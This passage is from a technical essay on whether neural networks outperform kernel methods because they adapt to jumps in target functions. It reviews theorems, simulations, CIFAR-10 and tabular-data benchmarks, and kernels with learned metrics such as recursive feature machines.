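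In the paper's worked example, a parameter ρ sets how fast the units shrink (α₁ in the paper's notation). The trained network reaches a rate of n^(−ρ/(ρ+1)), which doesn't depend on D. No linear estimator, including any network in the NTK regime, can do better than about

n^(−(v+D)/(v+2D)), with v ≈ 9.7.

The paper gives v ≈ 11.3, which seems to be an arithmetic error. The corrected value slightly strengthens the result. With ρ = 3, D = 10 and a million examples, the errors are 0.00003 for the network and 0.0001 for linear estimators, ignoring constants. As D grows, the bound for linear estimators approaches n^(−1/2), which is 0.001 for a million examples.

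These exponents are a poor guide to performance at realistic sample sizes. With ρ = 3, the scales in the example limit the second unit's output to at most about 4 × 10^(−25), and the limits for later units are smaller still. With a million training examples, the target is effectively a single sigmoid with small weights, a slowly varying function that linear methods can approximate well. The lower bound for linear estimators relies on later units as the sample size n grows, so it takes effect only at astronomically large n.

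The computing time is a more serious problem. The fast rate requires ν to grow in proportion to n, and Suzuki and Akiyama acknowledge that the number of steps could then grow exponentially with n. If it grew like exp(n/100), for instance, training on a thousand examples would take about 22,000 steps, and training on ten thousand would take about 10^43. They still call the algorithm tractable, but they prove only that it eventually gets close to the right distribution, without a useful bound on how long that takes.

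### Weight decay and uneven smoothness

*Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) studies networks with weight decay, the common penalty on squared weights. The networks are parallel, meaning that they add up the outputs of many separate ReLU subnetworks with L layers each. The theorem is about the network that exactly minimises the training error plus the penalty. It assumes nothing about the training method and does not show that a training algorithm would find this network.

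More layers make weight decay favor a few large components over many small ones. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves a ReLU subnetwork's output unchanged, provided the biases are adjusted to match. For a subnetwork of strength c, the weight decay penalty is therefore smallest when the strength is spread evenly over its L layers, and this minimum is proportional to c^(2/L).

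With L = 2, one subnetwork of strength 1 has the same penalty as a hundred of strength 0.01 combined. With L = 10, the hundred small ones have 40 times the penalty of the large one. The minimiser therefore keeps a few subnetworks and sets the rest to zero. This is similar to wavelet thresholding, except that the functions themselves are also learned.

Zhang and Wang prove that the minimiser comes close to the minimax rate on Besov functions when L is large, plus a constant error that shrinks exponentially with L. Only the strength of the weight decay needs tuning, provided there are enough subnetworks. But the guarantee improves slowly with depth. Take functions of one variable whose second derivative has bounded variation. The minimax rate is n^(−6/7), the best linear rate is n^(−5/6), and the proved exponent for the network is

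6(1 − 2/L)/(7 − 2/L).

This exceeds 5/6 only when L is above 62. For these functions, then, the theorem separates networks from kernel methods only at depths that few people would use for a regression problem with one input.

The theorem also excludes functions with jumps. It requires s − D/p > 1, where s is the Besov smoothness, but s − D/p is at most 0 for a step function. Zhang and Wang explain that a step requires unbounded weights.

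Their penalty formula suggests that this exclusion may be partly a limitation of the proof. Increasing a subnetwork's strength from 1 to 3,300, enough for a step with an error of 0.0001, multiplies its penalty by 3,300 when L = 2 but only by about 5 when L = 10. Depth keeps the weight-decay penalty on steep steps small, just as it lets them grow quickly under gradient descent.

Zhang and Wang also trained networks on two functions of one variable, a wave of varying frequency and a function with piecewise linear and piecewise cubic parts. The parallel network adapted to the rough and smooth regions about as well as trend filtering and wavelet denoising did, though its error at its best setting was slightly higher. After training, most of its subnetworks had shrunk to constants.

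An ordinary ReLU network behaved more like a smoothing spline, which is a kernel method, and did not adapt. This gives some reason to doubt the non-smoothness explanation, because most people train ordinary networks. However, the experiment used only two test functions, and other training settings might have changed the outcome.

### Recent work on training with jumps

None of these theorems shows that ordinary gradient descent reaches the fast rate on piecewise smooth targets. In recent work, Davis and colleagues train their sine-wave networks without gradient descent. Their algorithm adds one block of layers at a time until the error is small enough, drawing the frequencies for each block at random from distributions designed for that block. They developed it partly to avoid spectral bias.

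The theory behind this sampler assumes that the target is an ordinary integral of waves, which means the target must be continuous. For targets with jumps, Davis and colleagues use a weaker version of this assumption that holds at almost every point, so they have to test by experiment whether the sampler finds a good network.

Another approach is to change the network. In *SUPN*, Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues (2025) use a single hidden layer and replace the weighted sum inside each unit with a polynomial with learned coefficients. They trained more than 16,000 models on smooth, non-smooth and discontinuous targets with one, two or ten inputs. With similar numbers of weights, their networks often had lower errors than deep networks and varied less between runs.

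The theory assumes that training finds the global minimum, in which case every run on the same data would end with the same training error. Morrow and colleagues attribute the variation in deep networks' test error between runs to the networks' sensitivity to the optimiser and the starting weights. This suggests that Δ is often not negligible, even for functions of one or two variables.

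## Testing the explanation in simulations

In a simulation we choose the target function, so we can measure a trained network's true error and check whether its advantage over kernel methods disappears when we remove the jump from that function. Imaizumi and Fukumizu's 2018 paper includes a small simulation.

### The original experiment

The inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, and the target is

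f\*(x₁, x₂) = 0.2 + x₁² + 0.1x₂ on or above the line x₂ = 0.75 − 0.6x₁, and

f\*(x₁, x₂) = 0.7 + 0.01|4x₁ + 10x₂ − 9|^1.5 below it.

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The network has three hidden layers of three ReLU units each and 37 weights in total, and the optimiser Adam trains it from 100 random starts. The methods compared with it are a Gaussian kernel, a polynomial kernel and a trigonometric series, all tuned by cross-validation. The number of examples ranges from 100 to 1,500 in steps of 100, with 100 repetitions at each size.

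Imaizumi and Fukumizu report that the network always had the lowest error. They plot the mean and standard deviation of the log error but give no numerical values, so the plot is better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for any exact ratio between their errors.

The jump is small compared with the noise. From the formula, its size is 0.44 at the left side of the square, falls to zero near x₁ = 0.72, and reaches 0.45 with the opposite sign at the right side. The power of 1.5 makes the function rough only where 4x₁ + 10x₂ = 9, and that line does not pass through the lower region, so both pieces are smooth.

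### What the result leaves open

The edge is straight, which suits a ReLU network because two units can produce a step across any straight line. The experiment doesn't test whether the network can learn a curved boundary, where depth should help.

The methods compared with the network are also weak. The polynomial kernel has degree at most 2, so it can't fit a jump however much data it gets. For the Gaussian kernel, the paper lists the bandwidths tried but no values of the penalty λ. The comparison includes no tree or thresholding method, so we can't tell whether the network beats other methods that adapt to the outputs.

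The theory does not easily explain the network's lead at small n. Fitting p free parameters by least squares adds an error of about pσ²/n. Because ReLU units can be rescaled, one weight per hidden unit is redundant, so 28 of the 37 parameters are free and the error is about 0.07 at n = 100. The target's variance is about 0.053, so predicting the average output everywhere would give an error of about 0.056. A network that actually minimised the training error would therefore probably do worse than this constant prediction.

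Something else must have helped, such as stopping the training early, units that were never active, or the choice of starts. The paper draws the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution "with an adjusted mean" and doesn't explain the adjustment. If the adjustment was based on the target function, the network's fit used information that the competing methods didn't use. For the plotted example, the paper keeps the fit that minimises "an error" over the 100 starts, which would be fair if that was the training error but not if it was the true error.

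At n = 1,500, the same count gives the network an error of about 0.005. A moving average with the best window, about a third of the square's side, would also have an error of about 0.005, ignoring the square's borders. These rough estimates give little reason to expect a clear winner at this sample size.

### Reading the slope of a learning curve

If the error is Cn^(−r), plotting its logarithm against log n gives a straight line with slope −r. The constant C changes the line's height but not its slope, so a method can have the lower error at every n in an experiment and still have the slower rate.

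Logarithmic factors can hide a difference in rates. When α = β = 2, going from 100 to 1,500 examples reduces n^(−2/3) by a factor of 6.1 and the linear rate, n^(−1/3), by a factor of 2.5. But the proved bound for networks also includes (log n)², which grows by a factor of 2.5, so the whole bound falls by a factor of only 2.4, slightly less than the linear rate. On a log-log plot, the bound's slope is 2/log n − 2/3, which is −0.39 at 1,500 examples and −0.52 at a million. If the logarithms are only an artifact of the proof, the measured slopes should be closer to −2/3.

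Three features of an experiment can also distort the slope:

- A network of fixed size has some approximation error that more data can't remove, so its curve eventually flattens. The theorem lets the network grow with n.
- Without noise, kernel methods learn jumps faster. On a line, a window can shrink until it holds one or two examples, which gives a slope of −1 instead of −1/2.
- Averaging logarithms hides occasional failures. If nine runs have an error of 0.001 and one has 0.1, the mean error is 0.011, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 0.0016. The theorems are about the mean error.

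### A better test

A better test would vary the jump and the shape of the edge separately. Let g(x) be the signed distance from x to a slanted line or a circle. The target is either a step, which equals 1 where g(x) > 0 and 0 elsewhere, or a gentle ramp, 1/(1 + exp(−5g(x))). The step and the ramp have the same contours, so comparing them shows the effect of the jump.

A fifth target, a Gaussian random surface, would separate the effect of jumps from that of roughness in general. The surface can match the mean and covariance of a randomly placed flat edge, just as a Brownian bridge matches those of a random step on a line. Linear estimators then have the same average error on both targets, but no network can beat Gaussian process regression on the surface. A network that beats Gaussian process regression on the flat edges must therefore be using their shape. The match is exact only if each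 repetition draws a new random edge.

Four methods should compete on each target:

1. Kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel, with both the bandwidth and λ tuned.
2. Kernel ridge regression with the network's own NTK, calculated before training.
3. An ensemble of regression trees.
4. The trained network, with ordinary random starts and its size chosen on held-out data.

Repeatedly doubling n from 400 to 25,600 gives seven sample sizes, all small enough for exact kernel methods. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) tunes kernel ridge regression by exact leave-one-out cross-validation, using one matrix decomposition per bandwidth, and gives a fitting time of about a minute for 25,600 examples. If errors vary by about 30% between runs, 20 repetitions determine each slope to within about 0.04.

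With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the predicted slopes for D = 2, without logarithmic factors, are:

| Target | Gaussian kernel | NTK | Trees | Trained network, if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, straight or curved | near −1 | −3/4 at best | about −1/2 | near −1 |
| Step, slanted line | −1/3 | −1/3 | about −1/2 | near −1 |
| Step, circle | −1/3 | −1/3 | about −1/2 | −2/3 to −1 |
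| Gaussian surface | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 at best | −1/3 at best |

The NTK is slower than the Gaussian kernel on the ramps because the NTK has a kink, which limits how much it can gain from a very smooth target. For the circle, the slope of −2/3 applies to a network that approximates the circle by a polygon, and a network that represents curved boundaries could do better. The entries for trees come from counting the pieces a single tree needs, so averaging many trees may improve on them.

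The test should also measure the error near the edge separately from the error elsewhere. For a jump of 1 along an edge about as long as the square's side, the best window for a moving average narrows from 0.25 to 0.06 as n grows from 400 to 25,600, and the error falls from 0.031 to 0.008. Two thirds of this error is blur close to the edge. The rest is noise from using a narrow window across the whole square. The kernel's error far from the edge should therefore be higher for a step than for a ramp, while the network's should be about the same for both.

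### Results that would count against the explanation

The clearest evidence against the explanation would be a network that outperforms the kernel methods by as much on the ramps as on the steps, because the jump would then not be the cause of its advantage.

It would also be a problem for the explanation if the network's slope on the steps stayed near −1/3 at the largest sample sizes. Even if the network's error were lower at every sample size, training would not be achieving the theorem's rate. If the trees did as well as the network on the steps, the advantage would not be specific to networks.

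The results would support the explanation if the kernels and the network were close on the ramps and the Gaussian surface, but the network's curve was clearly steeper on both steps. The circle matters most because it is the only target in the test that needs more than one hidden layer.

With more inputs, finding the edge's direction becomes a larger part of the problem, so the ramps would matter even more as a control.

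### Later simulations

Several later studies cover parts of this test. *Deep Neural Networks are Adaptive to Function Regularity and Data Distribution* (2024) checks whether ordinary training reaches the fast rate in one dimension. The targets are sine waves with one, three, five or seven jumps, and the noise has standard deviation 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The paper uses Adam to train a fully connected network with about 17,000 weights, repeating the training 20 times in each setting. Theory predicts a slope of about −1 regardless of the number of jumps, and the paper reports slopes consistent with this.

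The noisy runs are encouraging, since no linear estimator can have a slope steeper than −1/2 with noisy data. The noiseless runs provide little evidence, because a kernel method would also reach about −1. The experiment includes no kernel method or other competitor, and no smooth target.

A comparison between trained networks and their own NTK comes from Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 units on noise-free labels of 1 or −1. In the first task, the label depends on a single input and changes across two parallel planes. In the second, it changes across the surface of a cylinder. They derived the slopes by a heuristic argument and found the simulations consistent with them:

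| Task | Predicted slope, NTK | Predicted slope, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel planes, D = 5 | −0.38 | −0.69 |
| Parallel planes, D = 10 | −0.36 | −0.68 |
| Cylinder, D = 3 | −0.43 | −0.50 |

These slopes are for the fraction of points misclassified. Taking the sign of a kernel method's prediction means its output can be discontinuous, so the limits for linear estimators don't apply, and the NTK does better here than the slope of −1/6 those limits would allow for D = 5.

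The trained network outperforms the NTK on targets with jumps, but Paccolat and colleagues attribute its lead to finding the relevant inputs. During training, the weights on those inputs grow to about √n times the size of the others, much like shrinking the irrelevant inputs. When they shrank the irrelevant inputs by this factor beforehand, the NTK performed almost as well as the trained network, which supports composition over non-smoothness as the explanation. In their formula, the gap vanishes if the label depends on every direction, as it does for a disc in two dimensions. However, the formula assumes that the network's only advantage is shrinking irrelevant directions, and because it covers only one hidden layer, it may miss what a deeper network gains on curved edges.

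*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) found that trained networks have no advantage on targets that are rough but have no clean edges. Its targets are Gaussian random functions on a sphere, much like the Gaussian surface in the proposed test but without noise. On rough targets, the NTK and a trained network with one hidden layer have the same predicted slope. On smooth targets, the NTK's is steeper. For a constant target with five inputs, ten times as much data is predicted to reduce the NTK's error by a factor of about 316 and the trained network's by about 56. Simulations agreed with these predictions, though with two inputs the network needed very long training. If the network clearly outperformed the NTK on targets with jumps, the contrast would be good evidence for the explanation.

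*Nonconvex sparse regularization for deep neural networks and its optimality* (2020) compares tuned kernel ridge regression, nearest neighbours, random forests, an ordinary network and a network with a penalty on non-zero weights. It tests them on six functions of ten inputs: two smooth functions, two compositions and two piecewise smooth functions. Each test uses 100 or 200 examples and is repeated 50 times. The sparse network had the lowest error on all six functions, including one that was a weighted sum of the inputs. Jumps can't explain its lower error there, because a linear function has none. For this function, the network also kept about 20% of its weights, or roughly 8,500 weights for 200 examples, so it was much larger than the small network in the theorems. The study can't estimate convergence rates because it uses only two sample sizes.

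Tree-based methods can beat networks on functions with jumps. *The art of BART* (2020) tests Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up many small trees and average over their possible shapes. On a piecewise smooth target with 1,000 examples and D = 2, 10, 20 or 50 inputs, BART clearly outperformed random forests and ReLU networks over 100 data sets per setting. The target has 2^D pieces, which suggests that it is cut along the input axes, and trees are especially good at fitting such cuts. A target with slanted or curved edges would make the comparison fairer.

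## Judging whether real prediction tasks have non-smooth targets

On real data nobody knows the target function, so we have to infer its smoothness from how well different methods perform. Much of the evidence comes from classification, where the outputs are labels such as "cat" or "truck". Labels always jump from one value to another, but that alone doesn't support the non-smoothness explanation, because the function a method has to estimate is usually not the label itself.

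### Labels, class probabilities and decision boundaries

Suppose we predict from body temperature whether a patient has flu, with label 1 for flu and 0 for no flu. Two patients with the same temperature can have different labels. The class probability p(x) is the share of patients at temperature x who have flu, and it may rise smoothly. For example, p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−3(x − 38))) rises from about 5% at 37 °C to about 95% at 39 °C. The decision boundary is where p(x) crosses 1/2, which in this example is the single point 38 °C.

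If we fit 0/1 labels by least squares, the target function f\*(x) is the expected label at x, which is the class probability p. The scatter of the labels around p counts as noise, with variance p(1 − p). The theorems about jumps therefore apply only if the class probability itself jumps.

Some real prediction tasks have non-smooth targets. If a benefit goes to everyone who earns less than 20,000 a year, eligibility drops from 1 to 0 at that income, and some people earn just above or just below it. Rules like this are common in administrative data, and they usually involve one variable at a time.

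### Classes with a gap between them

Labels that are fully determined by the input can still be easy for a kernel method to learn. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over two intervals, with class 0 from 0 to 0.4 and class 1 from 0.6 to 1. Because no input falls in the gap, a function with derivatives of every order can rise from 0 to 1 there and still match every label.

A moving average can exploit this by averaging the labels of all training inputs within 0.2 of x, which never mixes the two classes and includes at least about a quarter of the examples. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, so that σ = 0.3, the squared error with 1,000 examples is at most about 0.0004, and it shrinks like 1/n. If the inputs filled the whole interval and the jump could be anywhere, no linear estimator could guarantee an error below about 0.004, and the error would shrink only like n^(−1/2).

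A narrower gap needs more data. With the same noise and a gap of 0.01, the best window for a jump includes points from both sides of the gap until n reaches about 4,000. In high dimensions, it takes far more examples because small windows are nearly empty. A kernel method can then do badly because of the number of dimensions, even when the target has no jumps.

A classifier can also be accurate when its estimate of the class probability is poor. Suppose there is no gap and the class changes at 0.5. The straight line f(x) = x estimates the class probability poorly, with a squared error of 0.083, but it crosses 1/2 at the class boundary and so classifies every point correctly. Kernel methods blur jumps, but if the blur is equal on both sides of a straight boundary, the crossing point doesn't move. The lower bounds on squared error therefore imply little about accuracy, which most benchmarks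 measure.

Photographs are probably closer to the case with a gap than to the income rule. Some networks are right at least 96% of the time on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, so the probability of the most likely class must average at least 0.96. Few photographs are halfway between a frog and a truck. But where people disagree about what a picture shows, the class probability takes intermediate values, which makes a jump less likely. None of this measures the gap, which may be very narrow between similar classes such as cats and dogs.

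### Edges inside a picture

Whether an image classifier's target is smooth depends on how the label changes as the pixel values change, not on whether the pictures contain edges. The average brightness of a picture is a linear function of its pixels, and therefore smooth, however many edges the picture contains. Conversely, the label "brighter than medium grey" jumps at medium grey even if every picture is a single uniform shade.

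Edges do become jumps when the input is a position, as in the photograph of a hill. A neural field is a network that learns this kind of target: it takes a position in a picture and returns the colour there. *Kernel Reboot* (2026), which studies neural fields, notes that the infinite-width NTK can do much worse than finite networks and attributes this to the NTK's lack of feature learning. Neural fields fit the theorems of Imaizumi and Fukumizu better than image classifiers do, although pixel values often contain little noise, which makes jumps easier for kernel methods to learn.

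### Fixed kernels on photographs

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, worked out how to calculate the NTK of a convolutional network exactly and tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each with 32 × 32 pixels. They coded the correct class as 0.9 and every other class as −0.1, fitted these numbers with squared loss, and chose the class with the largest prediction. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the pictures) or other common aids. The best kernel, with 11 layers, classified 77.4% of the test pictures correctly, and the corresponding network 82.9%.

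With three layers and pooling, which averages the features over all positions in the picture, the kernel beat the network by 70.5% to 63.8%. Without pooling, the kernel was ahead at depths of 3, 4 and 6 layers and behind at 11 and 21. The labels were the same throughout, so the smoothness of the target cannot by itself determine which method wins.

Training settings also affect whether networks beat kernels. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared the two under many settings, mostly on CIFAR-10. In basic training, with a small learning rate and no weight decay, fully connected networks and convolutional networks without pooling did worse than their kernels. Combining weight decay with early stopping improved the convolutional networks without pooling by 10 to 15 percentage points, which put them ahead of their kernels. Fully connected networks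 caught up with their kernels when the predictions of several networks, trained from different random starts, were averaged.

Data augmentation can also reverse the ranking of networks and kernels. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists 69.4% accuracy for a fully connected network with augmentation and 64.1% for the corresponding kernel with 20 times the original data.

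The best fixed kernels copy the structure of a good network. Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, built a kernel from the operations of a ten-layer convolutional network, which compare small patches, average neighbouring positions and apply a nonlinear function. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of this kernel and of the matching network. The kernel score in the last row comes from Adlam and colleagues, who used a tuned version of the same kernel and somewhat different augmentation.

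| Training pictures | Fixed kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| With mirror images | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| With further augmentation | 91.2% | 96.0% |

### The share that jumps could explain

In the experiments by Shankar and colleagues, a plain Gaussian kernel scored only 57.4% on the original pictures, 33.8 points below the network. A kernel with convolutional structure closed 30.8 of those points. Both kernels are linear estimators, apart from some tuning, so this improvement cannot come from adapting to jumps in the labels. That leaves 3 points, or about 9% of the gap, for everything else that distinguishes a trained network from a fixed kernel.

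The 9% is a rough guide rather than a strict limit. A kernel that compares patches may lower the effective number of inputs, which would make any jumps easier to learn. The remainder looks larger if we count errors. The fixed kernel misclassifies 11.8% of the test pictures and the network 8.8%, and with further augmentation the figures are 8.8% and 4.0%. The kernel scores are also slightly inflated, because Shankar and colleagues tuned one adjustment, worth perhaps 0.3 points, on the test set.

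Changing the preprocessing gives a cleaner test. Whitening is a linear map that removes most of the correlations between pixels and evens out their variances. Because this map is invertible, it cannot create or remove a jump in the target. When Shankar and colleagues replaced whitening with simple rescaling, a five-layer kernel's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.7%, while its network's fell only from 89.8% to 87.8%. The gap grew from 4 points to 10, so about 6 of those 10 points came from how the kernel measured distances between pictures.

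This is somewhat at odds with earlier work on input variance, in which Ghorbani and colleagues found that evening out the variance by adding noise hurts kernels. Whitening probably differs because it amplifies fine detail already in the image, some of which is useful.

The learning curve of a fixed kernel on CIFAR-10 also fits poorly with jumps at arbitrary angles. The best kernel of Arora and colleagues reached 51.9% accuracy with 2,000 training images and 77.4% with 50,000, so its error rate fell roughly like n^(−0.23). For randomly placed flat edges, the error of a linear estimator falls like n^(−1/(D+1)). Estimates of CIFAR-10's effective dimension range from 9 to 28, and using these for D gives rates between n^(−0.1) and n^(−0.03), which are slower than the kernel's. The comparison is only suggestive, because the theoretical rate is for squared error and misclassification can fall faster.

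Limits on computing power may explain part of the remaining gap. With data augmentation, a network can train on a new variation of each picture with almost no extra computation. For a kernel method, a hundred variations of each picture make the table of similarities 10,000 times larger. Adlam and colleagues write that nobody knows how much of the gap data augmentation explains. They also trained a kernel on 1.6 million synthetic pictures that imitate CIFAR-10. It scored 89.1% on the real test pictures, and a standard convolutional network trained on synthetic pictures from the same source scored 89.0%. The two had different architectures and the network's score came from another paper, so this is a rough tie at best.

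Fixed kernels can also win on data other than photographs. Adlam and colleagues used them on six versions of a task of predicting how mutations affect a virus protein. They beat the best published result on three of them and fell short on the other three.

### Image kernels that learn from the labels

Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, let the kernel change during training. A deep kernel machine has several layers, like a network, but each layer holds a table of similarities between examples instead of a set of features. Training adjusts these tables to fit the labels. Milsom and colleagues compared it with a network of the same architecture, trained with either Adam or stochastic gradient descent:

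| | Deep kernel machine | Network, Adam | Network, stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.3% | 74.1% | 79.4% |

Switching the optimiser changed the network's accuracy by 0.8 points on the first set and 5.3 on the second, although the target was the same. Training details can therefore strongly affect a gap of 3 to 5 points between a network and a fixed kernel.

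Milsom and colleagues conclude that a lack of representation learning is increasingly likely to be the main reason fixed kernels fall behind. This is plausible, given that the best fixed kernel scored 91.2%. But the experiment does not show why the learned representation helps. The machine's tables of similarities depend on the labels, so it is not a linear estimator, and it could be adapting to jumps, to useful directions or to both.

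The study also illustrates that two methods can place decision boundaries about equally well and still differ greatly in how well they estimate class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the kernel machine and the Adam-trained network were equally accurate, but the average log-likelihood of the correct label was −0.36 for the kernel machine and −1.30 for the network (higher is better).

Learning curves have a similar limitation, because a matching slope is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) used the NTK to track the internal dynamics of networks on standard vision tasks, and found that performance can improve at similar rates even when those dynamics behave in opposite ways.

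### Smoothing the targets in tables of data

In tabular data, each row is an example and each column is a different kind of quantity, such as age or income. Non-smooth targets seem more likely here than in photographs, but networks have had less success with tabular data. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, 2022) compared three types of tree ensemble with four types of network on 45 datasets, with up to 10,000 training examples each. They tried about 400 hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset. The tree ensembles did better however many of these settings the comparison included.

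To find out why, they smoothed the training targets. The test used only the classification datasets with numerical columns and went as follows.

1. Keep the five columns that matter most to a random forest, and transform each so that its values follow a bell curve.
2. Replace each training label by a weighted average of all the training labels, with Gaussian weights that favour nearby examples. A length scale h sets how far the averaging reaches.
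3. Train every method on the smoothed labels and measure its accuracy on the original test labels.

Even a small h clearly reduced the accuracy of the tree ensembles, while the networks' accuracy barely changed. Grinsztajn and colleagues conclude that the targets are not smooth and that networks struggle to fit their irregular parts, in line with spectral bias. In one example, with default settings and only two columns of an electricity-price dataset, a random forest reached 85% accuracy and a network 80%. The forest learned irregular patterns along the date axis that the network missed.

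These results count against the idea that ordinary training gives networks a general advantage on irregular targets. They don't contradict the theorems, which compare the best-fitting network with linear estimators. The benchmark also included no kernel method, and one might have done even worse than the networks.

The trees' loss of accuracy is also weaker evidence of jumps than of fine detail, such as narrow regions of one class. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line and the class changes at a single point. Smoothing turns the jump into a ramp, but the ramp still crosses 1/2 at the same point, so a classifier loses no accuracy. Now suppose class 1 occupies only a short interval, with class 0 on both sides. If the interval is shorter than about 1.35h, smoothing lowers the value in the middle below 1/2, and class 1 disappears. A smooth but rapidly oscillating class probability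 would produce the same result.

Smoothing also removes noise from the labels. A network that had been using some of the fine detail might lose accuracy when that detail is removed but regain it because the labels are cleaner. These two effects could produce a flat curve, so a flat curve does not prove that the networks ignored the detail.

The choice of datasets also favoured irregular targets. Grinsztajn and colleagues left out any dataset on which a linear model came within 5% of both a network and a tree ensemble. This is reasonable in a benchmark meant to separate strong methods, but the remaining datasets don't fairly represent how smooth targets in tabular data usually are.

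### Rotating the inputs

Another experiment in the same paper separates the effect of jumps from the effect of their alignment with the columns. It multiplies the inputs by a random rotation matrix, which replaces each column with a mixture of all the columns. Every jump in the target keeps its size and sharpness, but a boundary such as "income below 20,000" no longer lines up with a single column.

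After the data was rotated, the networks did better than the tree ensembles, so the trees' lead had depended on the data's orientation and not only on irregular targets. This fits the theory of tree estimators, in which trees need many small rectangles to approximate a slanted edge.

Irrelevant columns explain part of the effect. A tree can ignore a column by never splitting on it, but rotation spreads the irrelevant information over every column. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, most methods lost less accuracy. Adding irrelevant columns without rotation also hurt ordinary networks more than tree ensembles. Like a Gaussian kernel, an ordinary network learns equally well whether or not the data are rotated, so it has to learn from the data which directions matter.

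### How far the tabular result extends

The trees' lead over neural networks may depend on dataset size. With 50,000 training examples instead of 10,000, the gap shrank in most cases, though few datasets were large enough for this check. Grinsztajn and colleagues also discuss a study by Kadra and colleagues, in which a network with a well-chosen mixture of 13 regularisation techniques was competitive with boosted trees after half an hour of tuning. They point out that some of the study's datasets were based on games, where the inputs fully determine the label, and that the network did especially well on those.

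Smooth kernels perform fairly well on small tabular datasets. On 90 datasets with at most 5,000 examples, Shankar and colleagues found an average accuracy of 83.4% for a Gaussian kernel and 83.2% for the NTK. In an earlier study of these datasets, the NTK had ranked above both random forests and the Gaussian kernel, but its advantage over the Gaussian kernel disappeared with more careful tuning. If the targets in these datasets have important jumps, a few thousand examples may be too few for other methods to exploit them.

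The 2022 ranking of methods for tabular data is also out of date. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes recursive feature machines, a type of kernel method, as state of the art for some tasks, such as tabular prediction.

### Kernels with a learned metric

Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced recursive feature machines in 2024. The method learns which directions in the input space matter and stretches the space accordingly. *xRFM* (2025) compares this to a supervised form of principal component analysis. With M as a D × D matrix, the algorithm is:

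1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Fit kernel ridge regression with a kernel such as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖_M), where ‖a‖_M = √(aᵀMa).
3. Compute the gradient of the fitted function at every training input, and form the average gradient outer product G = (1/n) Σ ∇f̂(xᵢ) ∇f̂(xᵢ)ᵀ.
4. Replace M by G, or commonly by its matrix square root, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose only the first of ten inputs affects the output. The first fit is imperfect, with an average squared slope of 1 along the first input and 0.01 along each of the others. The square root of G then has entries 1 and 0.1, so in the next round distances along the nine irrelevant inputs shrink to about 32% of their former length. The kernel becomes less sensitive to those inputs, so the next fit should be better and the following round can shrink those distances further.

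Networks appear to learn something similar. According to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that a network's average gradient outer product correlates highly with the covariance of its weights throughout training.

The method uses a single matrix M for the whole input space, so it cannot use a narrow window near an edge and a wide one elsewhere. The method is therefore useful for separating the effect of learned directions from networks' other abilities. For a flat edge at an unknown angle, nearly all the steep slopes point across the edge, so M can capture that direction and the problem becomes almost one-dimensional. With D = 10 and a million examples, the best linear rate falls from 0.28 to 0.001, ignoring constants, while a network's rate would be about 0.000001. For a ball-shaped region with inputs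 spread evenly around it, slopes point equally in all directions, so M stays proportional to the identity and the method has no advantage over the plain kernel with a well-chosen width.

If a smooth kernel with a learned matrix matches a network on a real task, learned directions explain the network's lead over ordinary kernels better than the ability to fit sharp jumps does. Such matches seem fairly common. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that recursive feature machines have achieved state-of-the-art results on tabular benchmarks and closed the gap to networks on certain vision tasks. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the paper uses the method for another purpose and only summarises earlier results. A match also would not prove that the target is smooth, because learned directions also help when the target jumps across a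 flat boundary.

Kernels with learned directions still don't match networks on every task. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the method to bring it closer to networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data. The best way to learn M is still unsettled, and *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives a different matrix to use in step 4. One of its test cases is modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7. Because the inputs are whole numbers, with space between them, a smooth function can fit every answer, so jumps in the target couldn't explain a kernel's failure to learn this task.

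### Separating the causes on one dataset

To investigate why a network beats a kernel on a particular tabular dataset, one can combine these tests by fitting a plain kernel, the same kernel with a learned matrix, a tree ensemble and the network. It is important to score the predicted probabilities as well as the accuracy, because a blurred jump affects the probabilities first.

If learned directions are the main cause, the kernel with the learned matrix should perform nearly as well as the network, both before and after a random rotation. If jumps aligned with the columns are the main cause, the trees should beat both kernels before the rotation and lose much of that advantage afterwards. Removing irrelevant columns first makes the comparison between trees and kernels easier to interpret.

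If only the network does well, the likely causes are curved boundaries or a composition that no single matrix can capture, which are difficult to tell apart on real data. A partial check is to measure the errors separately for test examples whose nearest training examples have mixed labels. If the network's lead comes mostly from those examples, it probably arises near the class boundaries. But the class probability could be steep but still smooth there, and a finite dataset can't distinguish a jump from a slope much narrower than the spacing between examples.
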